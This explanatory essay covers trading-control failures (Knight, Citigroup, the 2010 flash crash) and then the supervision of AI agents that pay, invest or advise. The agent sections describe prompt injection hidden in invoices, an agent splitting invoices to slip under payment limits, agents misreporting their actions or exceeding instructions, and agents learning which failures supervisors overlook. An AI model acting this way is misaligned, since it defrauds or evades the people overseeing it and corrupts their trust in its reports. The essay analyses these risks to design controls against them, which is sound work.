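If the positions built up evenly, they grew by almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at the account's own limit would have stopped the orders in about one second. A much looser limit of $100 million would have stopped them in about 41 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million if losses were proportional to the position. A check that compared the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered would also have caught the fault. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

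A person could not have judged the individual trades, but could have disconnected the system. Doing so after five minutes might have limited the loss to about $50 million. Instead, the technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. It agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the market access rule.

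### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Knight's software was faulty, but the mistake at Citigroup was made by a person, and most of the software worked as designed. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how, on a British bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker tried to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

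The trader did check the size, but a data feed had failed and the software used a price of −1 for each unit, so the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, which seemed right. At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once. A final window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

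| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The controls stopped most of the basket, but Citigroup still sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of shares in continental Europe fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA and PRA fined it a total of about £62 million.

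The hard block on individual orders was set at $2 billion. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most passed. There was no hard block on the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in May 2022. The FCA concluded that a block on the basket's total value would have cancelled every order before any shares were sold.

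That conclusion is right for this error, but a $4 billion limit is still 69 times the intended sale. If the trader had typed one extra zero and entered $580 million, the New York limit would not have stopped it. Smaller mistakes need a tighter check, such as one based on each share's usual trading volume. Citigroup had a hard block of this kind for orders that went straight to the market, but not for those sent through its algorithms. The FCA found that this block would also have stopped the whole basket.

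A better soft block could also have helped by making the trader retype the basket's total value, because the intended $58 million would not have matched the actual $196 billion. It is unrealistic to expect anyone to read 711 warnings, and the one about the total value showed only that the software could not calculate it.

Other people had almost 14 minutes to act. Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, the execution system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the team covering for it did not respond. When the market fell, the covering team phoned other desks and read the news to find out why. Assuming the sales were spread evenly over time, if someone had cancelled the basket a minute after the alerts, Citigroup would have sold about $100 million of shares instead of $1.4 billion. A separate control team received only a few of the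 alerts because its system had filtered out most of them. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader noticed at 9:07 that the desk's risk figures were wrong, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled at 9:10:30. A kill switch should work on the first attempt.

One of Citigroup's limits was also out of date. It suspended an order if the share price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have reduced the sales. If staff loosen a limit in an emergency, they should give the change an expiry date.

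### Whether to stop in a crisis

Knight and Citigroup should have stopped sooner, because they were trading by mistake. The decision is harder when a firm's systems are working and the whole market is falling. Stopping may break a spiral of selling, but it may also remove buyers the market needs.

Both happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began selling E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the fund's algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast traders bought many of the contracts, then sold them and began trading them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

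A simple model shows how such a loop works. Suppose other investors trade *B* contracts a minute, the algorithm sells *S*, and each contract it sells changes hands *k* times within the minute. In the next minute it sells

0.09 × (*B* + *kS*).

If *B* is 10,000, sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute when *k* is 1 and about 1,960 when *k* is 6, but they keep growing when *k* is 12. The algorithm treats high volume as a sign that the market can absorb more, even when much of that volume comes from its own selling. A minimum price or a fixed maximum per minute would have broken this feedback loop without anyone monitoring it.

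By 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 the exchange operator CME automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, but the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. A person had 13 minutes before the pause to stop the algorithm, long enough to notice that prices were falling fast. The size of the fund's contribution to the crash remains disputed.

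CME Group (2010) argues that the pause let traders provide the liquidity that led to the recovery. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting new orders accumulate, many of them from computers. The recovery was incomplete. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

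The harm from stopping was clearest in individual shares. Many trading firms had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. Some firms then returned cautiously, and others withdrew. Each decision was reasonable for the firm, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers, and a few traded for a cent.

When an exchange pauses a market, buying and selling stop together and new orders can collect, whereas a single firm that withdraws takes away its offers to buy while other firms go on selling. This difference explains much of the disagreement about stopping, and also why pausing only one exchange can make things worse, since the selling can move elsewhere. In Euromoney's *FX comment*, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, blamed "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" for worsening the disruption.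 In June 2010 the SEC approved coordinated halts, which CNNMoney (2010) described as a five-minute stop on all US exchanges if a share moved 10% within five minutes. Regulators later replaced this rule with price bands that move with the market.

Halts can also cause problems, because investors who expect one may rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached the first threshold soon after opening and the second within minutes of restarting. The authorities dropped the system after four trading days. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the thresholds were so close together that sellers had good reason to hurry.

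A halt also can't remove bad news. US exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, and on one of them the S&P 500 still closed 12% lower. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of a committee advising US regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news. A few seconds may be enough when buyers are only temporarily missing, but people need longer when they have to work out what has happened and what shares are now worth.

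How a firm should respond to a falling market depends on what its algorithm is doing. If the algorithm is selling a large position, pausing it takes no buyers out of the market, so a person should be quick to stop it unless the firm urgently needs to sell. If the algorithm normally offers to buy and sell all day, withdrawing may deepen the fall, so the firm can scale back its offers first. For example, it might bid for 1,000 shares at 20 cents below the last price instead of 10,000 shares at one cent below. It should withdraw completely if it can't trust its data or has reached its loss limit. Software can make these changes in milliseconds under rules that people wrote in advance, when markets were calmer, and a trader can then decide when to return to normal size.

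## Supervising AI agents that pay, invest or advise

A trading algorithm follows rules that programmers wrote, so the people who approve it know what kinds of orders it can send. An AI agent works out its own steps. If a firm tells it to pay suppliers, it may read emails, open invoices, search the accounts and send transfers in a sequence that nobody specified. People can approve the goal, but they can't list beforehand everything the agent might do to reach it.

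### One approval, many actions

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), describes the move to payments by AI agents as a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". Most payment rules were written for payments that each trace back to an instruction from the account holder. When she uses an agent, she gives it one broad instruction, and it may then make many payments that she never sees. The same instruction can also lead to different payments on different days, because language models generate text partly at random.

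Errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error only about 82% of the time (0.99^20), assuming errors are independent.

Each step can also look harmless. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails the agent new bank details. The agent updates the account number, matches an invoice to a delivery and pays it. These are all ordinary office tasks, but the money goes to the fraudster. He might also hide text in an invoice that the model treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. A reviewer who checks only the final payment sees a genuine invoice from a known supplier. She would have to read the whole record to find the problem, and the record for a single task can run to pages of searches, plans and messages.

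### Mandates and permissions

Davidovic and Tourpe recommend separating the decision to pay from the payment. The agent proposes a payment, ordinary software checks it against fixed rules, such as a limit on the amount, and only then does the payment system carry it out. The agent's reasons don't affect the check, however convincing they are.

The rules come from a mandate, a written statement of what the agent may do. A short instruction is rarely enough. Michael Lozanoff of J.P. Morgan Payments gave Tearsheet the example of "reorder office supplies". If the usual paper is out of stock, that instruction doesn't specify whether the agent should pay more or wait. A mandate would name the items, the suppliers, the maximum price and an expiry date. One technical standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, attaches a digitally signed mandate to the agent's actions so that others can check what the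 customer agreed to.

The mandate should limit the size of each payment, the total over a period, the number of payments and who may receive them. The firm should also give the agent no more access to its systems than the task needs. JPMorganChase listed this practice in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, along with making actions traceable and setting a point at which riskier actions go to a person. The firm should check permissions in combination, because an agent that can both approve suppliers and pay any approved supplier can pay anyone.

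Requiring approval for transactions above a threshold and delaying irreversible payments give people time to step in, but both have drawbacks. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that when a firm plans its payments as a whole, holding one for approval can leave it short of cash elsewhere. Staff also need a kill switch, preferably with milder settings, such as one that stops payments to new recipients but still lets payroll go out.

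The last control is a log that a person can read. The payment system should write it, since agents sometimes misreport what they have done. A daily check needs only one line per payment, showing the recipient, the amount, the invoice, the rule that allowed the payment and the running total. The full record can stay in storage until somebody needs it.

### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a manufacturer receives 1,000 invoices a month, most for less than €1,000. Its AI agent may pay an approved supplier if the invoice matches a purchase order and a delivery record. It may pay up to €5,000 per order, €15,000 per supplier in 30 days and €40,000 a day in total. It can't add suppliers, change bank details or edit orders. Each payment goes out the next morning, and staff can cancel it until then.

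| Payment | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €1,800 for packaging that matches the order and delivery | Runs alone | It is within every limit |
| €4,200 for steel, 12% above the price on the order | Waits for the buyer who placed the order | The buyer may have agreed to the increase by phone |
| €3,000 to a regular supplier with a new account number | Waits while an employee phones the supplier on the number already on file | A false change of bank details is a common fraud |
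| €900 to a firm that is not on the list | Waits until purchasing staff approve the firm | The agent can't approve suppliers |
| €24,000 for a machine part that matches the order and delivery | Waits for a manager | It is above the threshold |
| A second invoice with the same number and amount | Software blocks it | It is probably a duplicate |

If 80 invoices a month have to wait for a person to check them, and each check takes ten minutes, the work takes about 13 hours. Approving all 1,000 invoices at a minute each would take about 17 hours, and a minute is too short to phone anyone.

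A limit on each payment alone would be easy to evade. The supplier of the machine part could send five invoices for €4,800 instead of one for €24,000, and all five would pass. An employee might ask for this to avoid troubling the manager. The agent might do it unprompted if its instructions were to clear every invoice by Friday and the software had just rejected the large one.

The limit on each order stops the second invoice, which would bring the total to €9,600. If somebody has also split the order, the supplier limit stops the fourth invoice, which would bring the total to €19,200. The first three would still go out for €14,400, but if all five arrive on the same day, staff can cancel those three during the overnight delay. As with position limits in trading, the software has to count pending payments toward the limits.

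A patient fraudster could bill €4,800 every ten days and never reach the €15,000 limit. Staff would find this only by looking at totals over several months, where a supplier that is always just under the limit stands out.

The daily limit caps the damage if every other rule fails. Someone who reads the log each morning before the payments leave can stop a faulty batch before any money is lost, but if the log is read only once a week, up to €200,000 could be paid out over five working days.

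### How approving agents' work affects the approver

These controls still depend on the people who handle the exceptions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when called on to take over. AI agents add to the problem because users want the task finished but are also supposed to stop it if something is wrong. After many requests for permission, users stop reading them closely.

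Much of the evidence comes from programming. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found weaker critical thinking and fading skills among people who relied on automation. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions.

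Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would weaken their judgement further. An agent might also learn which failures its users rarely notice.

The loop is a hypothesis, and the paper contains no new experiment. Most of its evidence concerns people who used AI to do their own work, so its claim about supervisors is partly an inference. None of the studies described here involved payments. But good agents rarely make mistakes, which supports the worry. If an agent makes one mistake in 2,000 payments and a clerk checks 50 a day, she will encounter a mistake once every eight working weeks on average.

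The paper answers three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is still working. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers partly agree, but say that explanations can also increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. The third is that better-aligned agents will not need supervision. The researchers reply that agents will still fail sometimes, and that training on people's preferences cannot fix this if people prefer fluent answers that discourage checking.

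Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Group | How the manufacturer might use it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The clerk records what she would do with an exception before she sees the agent's proposal |
| Choice of decisions | She sees related invoices together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The firm plants errors and watches whether she still asks for documents when the amounts are large |
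| Training | She processes some invoices each month without the agent |
| Scheduling | She takes breaks and swaps tasks with colleagues |
| Role design | The employee who ordered the goods doesn't approve the payment |

Accounts departments have long separated ordering from paying, so the last remedy requires little change. Monitoring is more awkward because it is a form of workplace surveillance and staff may try to score well on the measure instead of serving its purpose, as Mitchell and colleagues admit. They did not test whether the remedies work together.

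### Live tests of trading agents

A live test avoids look-ahead bias because nobody knows the outcomes yet. The best recent result comes from *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Its practice account, which used no real money, returned 34.5% from 11 March to 28 August 2026, while SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, returned 14.4%. The account's maximum drawdown (its biggest fall from a peak) was also larger than SPY's. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, with a portfolio method that buys shares that have been rising, so its return is hardly evidence about language models.

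Agents with real money did worse. T.J. (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed two groups of cryptocurrency agents. In the first, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded for 21 days in February and March. The second, which ran from June to August with around 100 agents active at a time, lost money and trailed a benchmark of retail traders in the same market. T.J. also found that 43.2% of positions were at least 3% in profit at some point within a day, yet almost half of those closed at a loss. A mechanical rule for closing positions would have added 0.39 percentage points to the return on each.

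Earlier models had similar trouble with shares. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arena, opened on 19 November 2025, in which agents each traded US shares every hour with $10,000 of simulated money. Models that could explain finance well often struggled to act on important events. In *LiveOption* (2026), a benchmark of option trading, typical returns were negative in every task. When the researchers stopped showing agents their own portfolios, the average maximum drawdown roughly tripled.

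None of these runs is long enough to measure skill. Jia and colleagues' account beat SPY by about 20 percentage points in five and a half months. If the gap between such a portfolio and the index typically varies by 30 points a year, chance alone would produce a lead that large about one time in six. Thousands of accounts don't help much, because they all traded in the same market during the same three weeks.

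To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real advantage, a firm needs about

*T* = 7.84 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

years of results, where *δ* is the agent's true advantage over the index each year and *σ* is how much the gap varies. With an advantage of 4 points and a variation of 10, that is 49 years. The supplier will have replaced the model long before then.

Wang reached a similar conclusion by replaying past markets, where the results of a single one-year run were not enough to distinguish most models. The agents also earned as much without the news headlines they were supposed to interpret. Wang advises anyone choosing an agent to ask how much of its money was in shares, because an agent that holds more shares looks skilled whenever the market rises.

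A live run of a few weeks can still show staff whether an agent keeps to its mandate, how often software blocks its orders, and whether it makes the same choice given the same facts. T.J. replayed 416 recorded situations and found no reliable difference in decision quality between models, but large differences in consistency. A portfolio manager should therefore set an agent's loss limit as if it had no skill, and keep its mandate narrow even after a good year.

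### Customers' own agents

Banks also have to deal with agents that their customers use. Amazon's "Buy for Me" can buy from another shop's website. Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in September 2026, can see a user's accounts through the technology company Plaid and give guidance on spending and investments.

An agent that only advises can't lose a customer's money directly, but its advice may serve someone other than the customer. Davidovic and Tourpe mention personal finance apps that drew criticism for recommending cash advances when a customer's balance ran low, even when borrowing would leave her worse off. A single suggestion of this kind looks reasonable, so to find out whether the advice harms customers, the provider would have to compare outcomes for those who followed it and those who didn't.

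In October 2026 several large US banks restricted outside agents. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) quotes JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, telling investors that letting in just any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson said the bank blocks agents that try to log in with a customer's details but supports data sharing that the customer has authorised. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citigroup has a similar policy and that Bank of America said it would limit agents' access until it had settled who is liable for their payments. Bank of America also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. In November, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that JPMorgan was also blocking purchases by agents that customers had given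 their card details.

The banks' main argument is about liability. US banks generally have to refund unauthorised transfers, but a transfer cannot count as unauthorised if the customer gave the agent her password, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). She could therefore lose the money because of an agent's mistake that she didn't see.

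There is less evidence that such mistakes are common. The news site Axios reported that some agents had gone beyond their instructions, but EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The head of the broker Charles Schwab said his firm also blocks agents, but that there were few of them.

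Customers have a good reason to want agents that can move money. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, while an agent could move idle cash into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, that is $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. According to Albu, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimates that paying 3% on interest-free deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. The banks would therefore have a motive to keep agents out even if agents never made a mistake. The economist also warned that losing these deposits could leave banks with less cheap funding for loans.

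The case for blocking shared passwords is strong, because a password lets the agent do everything the customer can, and the bank may not be able to tell the two apart. The case is much weaker for blocking a narrow permission, such as moving up to $1,000 a month into a savings account in the customer's own name, because software can enforce that limit and the customer can usually move the money back. The German bank Scalable Capital allows limited access. Since August, its customers have been able to prepare trades through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, but they must approve each trade, and the assistants can't withdraw money.

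An executive at JPMorgan's payments business told This Week in Fintech that the bank was designing controls for AI agents, with limits on amount, frequency and time. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a standard for personal agents to identify themselves and show that they have the customer's permission. Under Visa's existing rules, platforms that let agents make payments must register, verify the user's instruction and keep records. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that a platform that follows these rules can still face claims from customers whose agent exceeded its authority.

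A signed mandate would make some of these disputes easier to resolve. If the customer allowed $1,000 a month and the agent moved $1,500, the parties can tell from the record that somebody failed to enforce the limit. But an agent could keep to the mandate and still leave her overdrawn by moving $900 the day before her rent was due. The parties may then still disagree about whether she understood what she had signed.
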